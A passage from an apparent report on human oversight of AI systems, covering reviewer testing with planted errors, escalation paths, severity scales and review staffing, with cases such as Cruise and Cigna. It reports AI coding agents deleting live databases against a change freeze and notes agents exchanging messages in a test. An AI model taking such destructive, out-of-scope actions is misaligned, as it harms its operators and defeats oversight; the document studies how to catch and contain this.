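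Evidence supplied by an AI may make its wrong advice more persuasive. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians kept their correct answer against wrong advice 92% of the time when none of the AI's citations seemed to support the advice, but only 34.8% of the time when one did. Each figure comes from only about two dozen cases, but the gap is large. The physicians had recorded their own answers first, a safeguard that Green considers promising, so forming an independent view does not guarantee that someone will keep it.

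**Time per case.** The programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of looking longer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. More time may do little for a reviewer who does not know what to look for, but one second is too short for anyone to check a medical file.

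**Workload and attention.** Eticas cites a suggestion that Spanish officers question VioGén less when they are busier. At Cigna, dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve treatment in advance, according to a ProPublica report republished by the American doctors' group PNHP. Medical directors complained that they could not do the job well in that time.

Attention can also fade when a system works well. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct result came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence at best.

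**Why reviewers may avoid overriding.** Sterz and colleagues warn that accountability can improve oversight or weaken it. People may pay more attention if they have to explain their decisions. But if only an override requires a report, agreeing is easier, and a reviewer who cannot fully justify a suspicion will keep quiet. Cigna's doctors received monthly scorecards of how many cases they had cleared, which rewarded speed and gave them no obvious reason to open a file.

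Requiring some extra work for an override is tolerable, since Allegheny's workers declined to investigate 34% of flagged cases even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval. An organisation can even out this work by asking reviewers to justify a sample of the outputs they accept as well as those they reject. Any promise not to punish people for stopping a system in good faith should also cover overrides of single outputs.

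The evidence is strongest for independent information, where the Allegheny study and the dermatology experiment had consistent results. The evidence for workload and personal consequences is largely testimony and plausible argument. No study here varied all four factors to find out which matters most.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

An organisation can test how well its reviewers perform by giving them known errors. To do this, it can adapt the procedure that *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out for calibrating the judgement of AI systems in science. A person independently establishes the right answer, keeps a verified reference and introduces one known error.

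The lender could take 100 old applications and have two experienced underwriters decide the right outcome for each without seeing the agent's decision. The lender would plant a wrong refusal in 50, for example by making the agent read a salary as zero. The other 50 would be correct refusals, because otherwise a reviewer who overrides every refusal would get a perfect score. The lender would then add the cases, unmarked, to the normal queue over several weeks, and would have to block any resulting letters or payments.

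Two rates matter. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and the false override rate, *f*, is the share of right outputs that they spoil. If a share *p* of the system's outputs is wrong, reviewing *N* outputs reduces the number of errors by

*N*[*pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*].

Suppose the underwriters catch 40% of wrong refusals and overturn 3% of correct ones, and both mistakes are equally serious. In a normal month, when 5% of refusals are wrong, they correct 20 out of every 1,000 refusals and wrongly overturn about 28, so the review does slightly more harm than good. During the payslip fault, when ten of every 22 refusals are wrong, they correct about 182 and wrongly overturn 16. The benefit and harm are equal when about 7% of refusals are wrong. Reviewers therefore need to become more selective as a system improves, because more of the decisions they might overturn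 are correct.

The catch rate depends heavily on which errors are planted. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that success depends on how detectable an error is, who the reviewer is and how they can intervene. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 75% of defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. The lender should therefore report a separate catch rate for each type of error and include types it has seen in real incidents. It should also plant errors sparingly, since reviewers who expect them will be more alert than usual.

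Small tests give rough estimates. If the underwriters catch 20 of the 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. Repeating the test narrows that range and may also help the reviewers learn. After the programmers saw their first-round results, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the gain.

Some work is too sensitive for planting errors in live cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider it unethical to run a randomised trial with wrong scores on real reports of child abuse. An agency could use closed cases in a simulation, but its staff might behave differently when no child is at risk. Tests in either setting should also check whether anyone stops an agent that keeps making errors, so the lender should plant ten similar errors in a row as well as single ones.

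### Green's objection and the reply

Green's deeper objection is that a requirement for human oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. Officials who would not trust an algorithm to decide alone may approve it because a person will check the result. If that person cannot catch its errors, the system still harms the public while giving them a false sense of security. The person may also take the blame, which Elish calls a moral crumple zone. After a wrong facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work.

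Many of these failures are arguably not a fair test of oversight. A Cigna doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim has the authority to override but can learn almost nothing about the claim in that time. Allegheny's workers had better support and corrected some serious errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that the work should be motivating and satisfying, since that may strengthen a reviewer's intention to do it well.

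Green accepts that better design could improve oversight but doubts that it could remove the problem. Organisations often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and the trial in Pakistan supports this.

A weakness of this reply is that supporters of oversight could attribute every failure to poor support, so no result would count against them. An organisation can avoid this by stating, before testing its reviewers, what support they will have and what catch rate would be good enough. If well-supported reviewers still fall short, the organisation should improve, restrict or stop using the system.

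Green similarly proposes that a government agency be required to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting it. Some financial regulators are also moving away from relying on a human reviewer. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the international Financial Stability Board consider it more important to retain overall accountability. Under that approach, the lender's executive who relied on underwriters to catch the agent's mistakes would have to explain to the board why catching 40% of them was good enough.

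## Escalation paths

A reviewer who notices that an AI system keeps making the same mistake has to get the warning to someone who can act on it. An escalation path is the set route that the warning takes. It has six parts, and for a sudden rise in refusals the lender might fill them in like this:

| Part | At the lender |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent refuses more than 45% of applicants over two hours |
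| First recipient | The incident lead on call |
| Content of the warning | The refusal rate, when it rose, what the agent is still doing and how to stop it |
| Powers of the recipient | To restrict or stop the agent without asking anyone |
| Next recipient | A deputy, then the executive accountable for the agent |
| If nobody answers | The agent stops |

When the payslips changed, the lender's escalation path specified only a first recipient, the product manager, who was on leave. With a trigger and a deputy, the warning would have reached someone sooner, but that person would still have needed permission to stop the agent. Iyer calls this missing permission an "authority gap", where an alarm goes off but nobody has the authority to roll the system back.

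A warning should separate what someone saw from what they think caused it. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders correctly traced an alert to a hacking test. A manager who heard only that explanation would not have learned that the agents were exchanging messages.

People who escalate a concern are asking for a decision, which ordinary reporting doesn't require. A manager can read the lender's weekly refusal figures and file them, but an escalated warning stays open until somebody decides what to do. Whistleblowers go outside the set route, often to a regulator or a journalist, usually because they believe the people on it are part of the problem or have ignored it. The two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives about poor monitoring were escalating a concern, while speaking anonymously to the New York Times was closer to whistleblowing. A good escalation path lets people skip a recipient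 whose own decision is in question, since otherwise they can only keep quiet or go outside.

### How far up a warning should go

An executive who received every warning would have little time for anything else. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, models how organisations avoid this. Workers learn to solve the common, easy problems and pass the rarer, harder ones to specialists. This arrangement makes sense when it is hard to work out in advance who can solve a given problem.

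In a simple model, *N* warnings arrive each week, the people below the executive resolve a share *F* of them, and each of the rest takes *h* hours of the executive's time. The executive spends *Nh*(1 − *F*) hours a week on warnings. Suppose the lender gets 100 warnings a week and each takes 15 minutes. Handling them all would take the executive 25 hours. If an analyst resolves 80 of them first, the executive needs five hours. If a product manager then resolves another 15, that falls to an hour and a quarter.

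The five hardest warnings now pass through two people before they reach the executive. If each person takes 45 minutes to answer, examine the problem and pass it on, the executive hears about it 90 minutes late. During the payslip fault, that delay would mean 15 more wrongful refusals. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* reports that early empirical research supports many of the theory's implications. But the survey covers economic questions such as wages, firm growth and trade, so it is weak evidence about emergencies, when delay matters far more.

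The lender can avoid most of the delay. Sometimes the trigger, such as the agent sending an applicant's data to a stranger, already shows who needs to act, and the warning can go straight to that person. Stopping the agent also takes much less knowledge than repairing it, so the analyst can stop it first and then escalate the problem. The executive may still hear about the problem 90 minutes late, but the agent won't refuse any applicants in the meantime.

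A hierarchy also depends on people recognising when a problem is beyond them. In Garicano's model, workers know when they have failed to find a solution, but an AI failure can look solved when it isn't. This happened with OpenAI's June alert after staff found its source.

### One person in charge

Firefighting agencies in California developed incident command after struggling to coordinate during the wildfires of 1970. Under this system, one person takes charge of the response, whatever their usual rank, and stays in charge until they explicitly hand over to someone else. Microsoft also recommends a single incident lead in its guidance on AI incidents. The lead need not be the best technical expert present, because the job is to combine what the experts know and make sure somebody decides.

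In a hierarchy, staff pass a warning along until it reaches someone who knows enough to handle it. An incident lead instead keeps the warning and calls in whoever can help, including people several ranks higher. On the Monday of the payslip fault, the lender's heads of lending and IT spent three hours agreeing what to do. Under an incident lead system, an experienced analyst could lead the response on a Friday evening, with both department heads on the call to answer questions.

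The lead can also order a stop before anyone understands the fault. Microsoft advises security teams to contain the harm first and investigate in parallel.

A lead who knows little about the system may follow the most confident expert. An analyst serving as lead may also hesitate to overrule a department head who has a say in the analyst's next promotion. The lender should therefore put the lead's powers in writing, and its executives have to accept in advance that they may take instructions from someone junior.

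A hierarchy works well for the 100 warnings of an ordinary week, most of which are minor. Once a warning reaches a certain severity, the incident lead should take over and say so, because people who don't know someone is leading will keep passing the problem up. A long incident also needs planned handovers between leads, because exhaustion can impair judgement, as Microsoft warns.

### Mandatory triggers and discretion

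A trigger obliges someone to escalate, so they don't have to decide whether to wake a senior colleague. It also protects them, because they can point to the rule. No list of triggers can cover failures that nobody predicted, but people can still react to them. The lender can therefore require staff to escalate when a trigger applies and also allow them to escalate whenever something worries them.

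Escalation triggers work only if someone can tell whether their conditions are met. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, criticise the EU AI Act for referring to "serious harm to a person's health" when developers have no way to measure seriousness. One threshold in California's SB 53 requires an incident to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy over $1 billion worth of property. That is easy to check, but it excludes a data breach that causes moderate harm to 10,000 users. Gomez and colleagues prefer the graded figures in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers the computer systems of financial firms. Its thresholds include effects on more than 10% of users, a duration of more than 24 hours and a cost above €100,000.

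Many triggers also require proof of harm, which may come too late. Under World Health Organization rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues want similar triggers for AI where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer may see its model help someone make a weapon but be unable to see what that person does next.

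### A severity scale for the lender's agent

A severity scale ranks incidents by how much harm they cause or could cause, and sets a response for each rank. Many technology companies count downwards, so that "Sev-0" is the worst. The lender's scale counts upwards:

| Level | Trigger | First recipient | Permitted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One decision looks wrong | Underwriter on duty | Correct the decision and record the cause |
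| 2 | The agent refuses more than 40% of applicants over two hours, or three complaints in a day seem to share a cause | Analyst on duty | Send every refusal to a person for checking, or stop the agent |
| 3 | The agent refuses more than 45% over two hours, or nobody can explain a level 2 warning | Incident lead on call | Stop the agent, and call in the provider and any member of staff |
| 4 | The agent acts outside its task, for example by changing loan records, or a fault has affected 100 applicants | Incident lead and accountable executive, at the same time | Stop the agent and cut off every system it can reach; the executive decides whom to tell outside the company |

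If the underwriter or the analyst does not answer, the warning moves up a level. The lender must also set a deadline for each person to respond. On the Friday of the payslip fault, the warning would probably have gone straight to level 3.

Anyone should be able to raise the severity level, but only the incident lead should be able to lower it, because the first reports of an incident are often incomplete. Severity also depends on more than numbers. Microsoft notes that false medical information is more serious than a wrong answer to a trivia question, and concludes that a severity scale can guide judgement but not replace it. At the lender, 10 wrongful refusals of emergency loans could do more damage than 50 wrongful refusals of holiday loans.

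### Failures that raise no error

Ordinary software often fails in ways that other software can detect and raise an alarm about, such as crashing, returning an error or slowing down. An AI agent can do harm without showing any of these signs. The lender's agent read every payslip, reached a decision and sent the letter on time. One of Iyer's examples is a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 during a freeze on all changes. A database treats a deletion by an authorised user as a normal command, so the deletion need not produce an error.

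A person or another program therefore has to understand what the agent did. Iyer recommends triggers for irreversible actions outside the agent's task, new permissions acquired partway through a job, and tools that don't behave as documented. Unexpected sequences of actions also need a trigger, because a sequence can be harmful even if every step in it is allowed. The lender might let its agent read bank statements and write emails, but the agent should never email one applicant's bank statement to another.

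A check of this kind would have caught the payslip fault sooner than the refusal rate. Employed applicants almost never have a salary of zero, so the lender could raise an alarm after three zero salaries in an hour. These readings caused ten wrongful refusals an hour, so the alarm would have gone off within about 20 minutes. But somebody would have had to think of that check beforehand, whereas the refusal rate can reveal many faults.

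Microsoft warns that many organisations do not yet monitor their AI systems for unusual outputs and may first hear of a failure from customers, as the lender did, or from social media. Privacy settings that limit what a system records can also make it hard to reconstruct an incident, so an organisation has to decide beforehand how much to keep.

Warnings can also get lost between two teams. In one of Iyer's scenarios, an update makes a model's outputs more variable without changing their average. The team that runs the model sees nothing outside its limits, while the team that uses the outputs sees occasional faults that look like bugs in its own software. Iyer proposes that both teams name an owner for the connection between them. That owner needs authority over both sides, because restoring the old model does not undo what the second team has already done with the bad outputs. For example,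 if the lender's provider withdraws a faulty version of the agent, the lender will already have sent out refusal letters.

Iyer asked three senior engineering managers whether the model behind these recommendations was realistic. They recognised nearly all the scenarios and team characteristics from experience or thought them plausible. Two wanted the teams that receive AI outputs to allow for variability in those outputs, but did not expect the teams to do so.

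### Criteria for escalation between states

The lender's call-centre staff missed the fault on Saturday because they judged each call separately. Gomez and colleagues find the same weakness in AI incident rules, and propose eight criteria that include a test for patterns. Their criteria are for deciding when an incident needs coordination between countries. An assessor works through them in order:

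| Criterion | Question for the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help to cause the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) leak, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents, so that they count as one? |
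| 5. Harm | Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require international coordination? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did it reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries? |

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means that states need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

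The test for patterns mattered in the case of xAI's chatbot Grok, whose users created sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score two or three for severity, but that millions together reach four or five. But they report that on their detailed scale, the case did not reach level 4 in any category of harm. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have depended partly on the assessors' judgement, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that others might judge some incidents differently.

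A company could copy the test for patterns, as the lender does when it treats three similar complaints as one problem, but it should not copy the whole list. One of the three discarded cases concerns a user who carried out a school shooting after OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations. OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities. Gomez and colleagues discard the case because AI was a possible means of detecting the danger, not a cause of it. A company should still rank a warning like that near the top of its severity scale.

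### Cruise and the facts that more than 100 people had

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told the authorities, and Cruise filed the firm's report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

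Cruise's response team alerted staff by pager within 20 minutes. By 11:30 p.m. the team had raised the incident from Sev-1 to Sev-0 on the company's severity scale and paged up to 200 more people, many of whom joined an online "war room".

The news of the dragging took longer to arrive. A contractor at the scene saw a trail of blood and photographed it, but had instructions to bring the phone to Cruise's offices instead of posting the pictures in the usual channel. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't notify staff until 6:28, after it had processed the rest of the car's data. Meanwhile, an engineer worked out from other data that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath, and posted this at 3:45 a.m. in the war room's chat, which had 77 employees in it. Managers discussed the dragging in meetings at 6:00 and 6:45, so more than 100 employees had received the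 information before Cruise met any officials that day.

The engineer who had posted the message attended all four of Cruise's meetings with officials on 3 October. The plan was to play the full video and wait for questions.

| Officials | What Cruise's speakers knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | The engineer knew about the dragging; the vice president for government affairs says she did not | The connection faltered, and nobody discussed the dragging |
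| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | In a preparatory meeting, a Cruise lawyer had called the car's movement the "biggest issue" | The video cut out, and Cruise did not mention the dragging |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Some knew; the chief legal officer says he did not | Cruise staff recall a faulty connection, while the DMV says the footage ended before the dragging; Cruise did not mention it |
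| City transport, police and fire officials | Two of the four had never seen the full video | The video played properly, officials asked about the movement, and Cruise confirmed it |

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) emphasises that staff who had to explain the crash learned of the dragging "on the fly", while watching the video with officials. That was true of some of them, but the team that met NHTSA had prepared an answer about the car's movement and never gave it, so ignorance only partly explains why staff did not mention the dragging.

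A chat message to 77 people informs them all but doesn't oblige any of them to act. Cruise had a response plan with an incident commander, but at least one employee told the investigators that staff had abandoned it as "too manually intensive", and Quinn Emanuel found other facts that seemed to support this. Quinn Emanuel concluded that "there was no captain of the ship". Nobody had the job of making sure that every speaker knew about the dragging and raised it, and nobody compared the four meetings afterwards, which would have shown that officials had asked about the dragging in only one.

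A smaller mistake a week later shows that information can fail to get through even when someone asks for it. A paralegal preparing a follow-up report to NHTSA asked colleagues for any updates, particularly on the pedestrian's condition. One colleague replied that there were none, but meant only that there was no news on that. The paralegal thought the reply covered all updates and reported to NHTSA that nothing had changed.

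A better escalation path would not have fixed everything, because two questions did reach people with the authority to decide, and they chose badly or at least riskily. Senior leaders discussed the dragging that first morning and decided not to correct what the company had told the media, so staff went on telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. In the early afternoon, engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a repair, and the chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it.

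Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators, though some staff seemed relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. The firm did not interview any regulators, and its clients were the companies it was investigating. Smith (2024) points out that the report Cruise filed covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

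The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, and the company soon paused its driverless cars everywhere. Cruise's leaders had disbanded their large crisis team in less than a day. Quinn Emanuel recommended a small team that stays in place until the crisis is over and makes sure that anyone who speaks to officials has the latest facts. An organisation could go further by requiring anyone who learns an important fact to tell the incident lead directly, and requiring the lead to confirm that everyone speaking to officials knows it.

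### Alarm fatigue and needless escalation

People who receive too many alarms stop paying attention to them. Knight Capital's staff received 97 emails about the faulty function but did not generally read such messages. Adding triggers to an escalation path could therefore make it less effective.

The lender can estimate how serious this problem would be. Suppose it checks the refusal rate every two hours, and the agent normally handles 80 applications in that time and refuses 30% of them. If applications are independent, chance alone will push the rate above 45% about seven times a year, and above 40% about 93 times. A 40% threshold has a more than 99% chance of catching the payslip fault in the first two hours, compared with about 95% for a 45% threshold. But if there is one real fault a year, roughly one alarm in eight is real at the 45% threshold, and only one in 94 at the 40% threshold.

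That is why crossing the lower threshold only requires the analyst on duty to look at some refusals, while crossing the higher one triggers a call to the incident lead. Some of the 93 alarms will still waste the analyst's time, but the analyst only has to wake someone else for an alarm they can't explain.

Microsoft argues that an unnecessary escalation does little harm, while a late one can do a great deal. This is a good reason to escalate when in doubt, but a weaker defence of a trigger that prompts a doubtful escalation every few days, because each false alarm makes the next alarm easier to ignore.

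Some harms never stop, so a trigger that responds to any harm would never switch off. If 5% of the agent's refusals are wrong in a normal month, the lender wrongly refuses about 14 people a day. Gomez and colleagues describe the same problem on a larger scale, citing OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Escalation becomes meaningless if that figure triggers it permanently, but nobody responds to the harm if it never does. They propose watching for abnormal changes in how common, severe or widespread the harm is.

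This has its own drawback, because a system that has always been harmful looks normal. Gomez and colleagues warn that, without shared definitions, developers will in effect set their own baselines. The lender should therefore also set a limit on wrongful refusals that does not depend on its past record.

Managers may worry that staff will pass every problem up to avoid responsibility. If the lender's analyst solved only 50 of the 100 weekly warnings instead of 80, and nobody stood between the analyst and the executive, the executive would spend 12 and a half hours a week on warnings instead of five. The lender can reduce the number of escalations by telling the analyst how each case ended, so that the analyst can solve similar ones, and by changing triggers that keep producing false alarms. Reprimanding the analyst would also reduce escalations, but it might stop the analyst from reporting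 a case like the one about the payslips.

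## Setting deadlines for human review

Each person on the lender's escalation path needs a deadline, since otherwise one of them could leave a warning unanswered all weekend. The deadline for stopping a harm has to depend on how fast the harm happens, because a round number such as one hour may be too long for one failure and needlessly short for another. Laws set some of the deadlines for reporting an incident afterwards.

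### Working back from the harm

People can prevent a harm only if four stages together take less time than the harm does:

detection + notification + decision + action < time until the harm occurs.

Some failures do all their harm at once, as when an agent deletes a file. The harm from the lender's agent grew every hour, so the lender must first decide how much harm it will accept from a single fault. If its board sets a limit of 30 wrongful refusals and the agent makes ten an hour, the four stages must take no more than three hours in total.

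| Stage | Time taken in the payslip fault | New limit | Wrongful refusals by the end of the stage, under the new limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 63 hours | 2 hours | 20 |
| Notification | 5 hours | 30 minutes | 25 |
| Decision | 3 hours | 20 minutes | 28 |
| Action | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 30 |

The lender should first set aside time for the stages that its staff cannot speed up. It needs up to two hours of figures to tell a fault from chance, and holding the refusal letters in its own mail system takes ten minutes. That leaves 50 minutes for staff to answer and decide. The incident lead, a deputy and the accountable executive each get ten minutes in turn to answer, and whoever answers gets 20 minutes to decide.

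If the lender could stop the refusals only by asking the provider, whose contract allows it four hours to act, detection and action alone would take six hours, during which 60 applicants would be wrongly refused. No deadline for the lender's own staff could then keep the total to 30. The lender would have to change the contract, find another way to stop the letters, or admit that its real limit is higher.

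The lender can also give itself more time. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents while they run, uses the term "reversibility window" for the time in which someone can still undo an action without the cost growing. The lender could widen that window by sending refusal letters only at noon on working days. Friday evening's mistaken letters would then still have been unsent when the analyst checked the figures at nine on Monday. Applicants would hear bad news later, but that is a small drawback compared with 630 wrongful refusals.

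The times in the sum have to be realistic. In its 2007 guidance on manual actions by plant operators during a fire, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares the time available with the time required and allows for differences between people and conditions. Operators may be frightened or wearing breathing apparatus, and somebody has to find the key to a locked area. Similar delays can occur in an AI incident, for example if the incident lead's password has expired. Raftari proposes timing alerts and stops under a realistic workload, with several agents running at once, and comparing the results with the shortest time in which an agent has done harm. The lender could do this in unannounced drills at night, and should base its deadlines on the slow results.

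*Being On-Call*, another chapter of Google's handbook, similarly bases response times on how much downtime a service can tolerate. A service that must be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in three months, so an engineer who takes 13 minutes to respond has used up the whole allowance before starting the repair. Typical response limits are five minutes for urgent services and 30 minutes for the rest.

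### Failures that take seconds

In April 2026 the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports founder Jeremy Crane's account that a single command to the cloud provider, Railway, erased both the database and its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours. An engineer who took the full five minutes allowed by Google's limit would have arrived 291 seconds after the deletion finished. Even someone watching the screen could hardly have read the command, understood it and acted in nine seconds.

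No human deadline can satisfy the timing condition here, so shortening the deadline won't help. The protection has to be in place before the agent acts. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes several missing protections. Railway's system did not require confirmation, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach across environments. If Railway had kept deleted data for two days, the same command would have been a slow failure that an engineer could have reversed within that time.

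Raftari concludes that a control must pause the agent before harmful actions that would happen faster than any alert. American nuclear engineers have a standard for a similar choice. According to GlobalSpec, which sells technical standards, it gives a basis for deciding whether an operator may perform a safety action or a machine must do it automatically.

Requiring approval before an agent acts changes the purpose of the deadline. In Besanson's example, an agent that buys goods for a company must hold any purchase order of €50,000 or more until a manager approves, changes or refuses it. If nobody decides within 600 seconds, the system refuses the order. Holding the order protects the company from a bad purchase immediately, so the deadline only limits how long a good order waits.

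Approvals take up reviewers' time, so an organisation can't require one for every action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, and that people approve any action that is irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact, reaches outside the organisation, or is one the system has low confidence about. Under this rule, PocketOS's agent could have edited files without approval but would have needed it to delete the database. When risky actions happen too fast for people to approve, as with Knight Capital's 1,500 trades a second, the organisation has to rely on an automatic limit.

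### How many reviewers a deadline needs

A 30-minute deadline does little good if every reviewer is busy. Suppose the lender now runs several agents, and one review desk handles all their alerts. The desk receives ten alerts an hour, and each takes 15 minutes to review. That is two and a half hours of work every hour, so three reviewers seem to be enough.

Call centres have a standard formula for this problem, known as Erlang C, which Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum explain in *Telephone Call Centers* (2003). The chance that an alert waits longer than a time *t* before a reviewer starts on it is

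*C* × exp(−(*cμ* − *λ*)*t*).

| Symbol | Meaning | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| *λ* | Alerts that arrive per hour | 10 |
| *μ* | Alerts that one reviewer can finish per hour | 4 |
| *c* | Number of reviewers on duty | 3 or 4 |
| *cμ* − *λ* | Spare capacity, in alerts per hour | 2 or 6 |
| *t* | The waiting limit, in hours | 0.5 |
| *C* | The chance that every reviewer is busy, so that a new alert has to wait at all | 0.70 or 0.32 |

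The expression exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. To find *C*, let *a* = *λ*/*μ*, the number of reviewers that the work would occupy on average, which here is 2.5. Then let

*S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*c*−1)/(*c*−1)! and *B* = *a*^*c* / (*c*!(1 − *a*/*c*)),

where *c*! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *c*. Then *C* = *B*/(*S* + *B*). With three reviewers, *S* is 6.625 and *B* is 15.625, so *C* is 15.625/22.25, or 0.70. The chance of waiting more than half an hour is therefore 0.70 × exp(−2 × 0.5), about 26%.

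| Reviewers | Share of the time each is busy | Average wait | Alerts waiting over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 21 minutes | 26% |
| 4 | 63% | 3 minutes | 1.6% |
| 5 | 50% | 47 seconds | 0.1% |

Adding a fourth reviewer cuts late alerts by more than 90%. Waits are short because the four reviewers have nothing to review for over a third of their shift, so cutting staff to save money would make alerts wait longer.

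Besanson uses the same formula and calls a review ineffective if the *average* wait is longer than the reversibility window. That test is too lenient: with three reviewers and a 30-minute window, the average wait is only 21 minutes, yet one alert in four waits more than 30 minutes. An organisation should instead decide what share of alerts may be late. It should also subtract the time a review takes from the deadline, because the formula covers only the wait before the review starts, and the decision comes about 15 minutes after that.

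If alerts double to 20 an hour, the formula no longer applies, because four reviewers can finish only 16 and the queue grows by four an hour. After two hours, about eight alerts are waiting, and each new one waits half an hour. Seven reviewers would bring the share of late alerts below 1%. Besanson wants organisations to choose their triggers and staffing together, since a more sensitive trigger produces more alerts. Besanson also suggests escalating earlier when the queue is slow, but this produces more alerts too, so it helps only if the time gained is longer than the extra wait.

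Covering nights and weekends takes far more people than the formula suggests. Keeping four reviewers on duty at all times requires 672 hours of work a week, or 17 people working 40-hour weeks, without allowing for holidays. An on-call rota needs fewer people because they can sleep until an alert wakes them, but Google still calls for at least eight engineers for a round-the-clock rota at one site, with two on call at a time and each on call one week in four. It also allows no more than two incidents per 12-hour shift, since each takes about six hours including follow-up. An organisation with only three engineers who know the system should not promise a five-minute response at all hours.

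### Why incidents break the formula

Gans and colleagues list the formula's assumptions. Alerts arrive at random and at a constant average rate. Review times vary randomly around a constant average and do not depend on one another or on anything else. Reviewers take alerts in order of arrival, and the queue has had time to settle into a steady pattern. No item leaves the queue before it is handled, which is unrealistic for telephone callers but reasonable for alerts. Brown et al. (2005), in *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, add that the formula ignores differences in skill between staff and differences between the cases they handle.

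The predicted curve for waiting times still holds fairly well on ordinary days. Gans and colleagues plot the average wait at a small call centre against how busy its staff were, for 3,867 hours in 1999. The points follow the curve, with waits rising steeply as staff become fully occupied.

During an incident, when timely review matters most, one fault can set off many alerts at once. Suppose 40 arrive in the same minute and all four reviewers are free. They start on four immediately and on eight more in the next half hour. The other 28 miss the deadline, which makes 70% of the alerts late, compared with 1.6% on the lender's staffing plan. The last of the 40 waits two and a quarter hours, and new alerts join the queue in the meantime.

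Google's engineers try to group related alerts so that one incident produces roughly one alert. If the 40 alerts all came from the payslip fault, grouping them would let one reviewer stop the agent and deal with them all. An alert with a different cause could be missed in the group, so someone should check the remaining alerts once the agent has stopped.

Reviewers also work differently when the queue is long, since they may speed up or get tired. This breaks the assumption that review times depend on nothing else. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a tiring reviewer of AI agents' actions and finds that past a certain point, sending the reviewer more cases makes the whole system less safe, because each extra case makes the reviewer more likely to approve the next without thinking. This result comes from a model, not an experiment with people, but it is a reason to doubt that busy reviewers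 give the same protection as less busy ones just because they meet their deadlines.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. (Waymo, 2026).

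Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In unclear cases, a car may request a remote worker's confirmation that it can go, and it waits until someone answers. Waymo set this rule when it had far fewer cars. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's first account of the day, says the rule worked in smaller power cuts.

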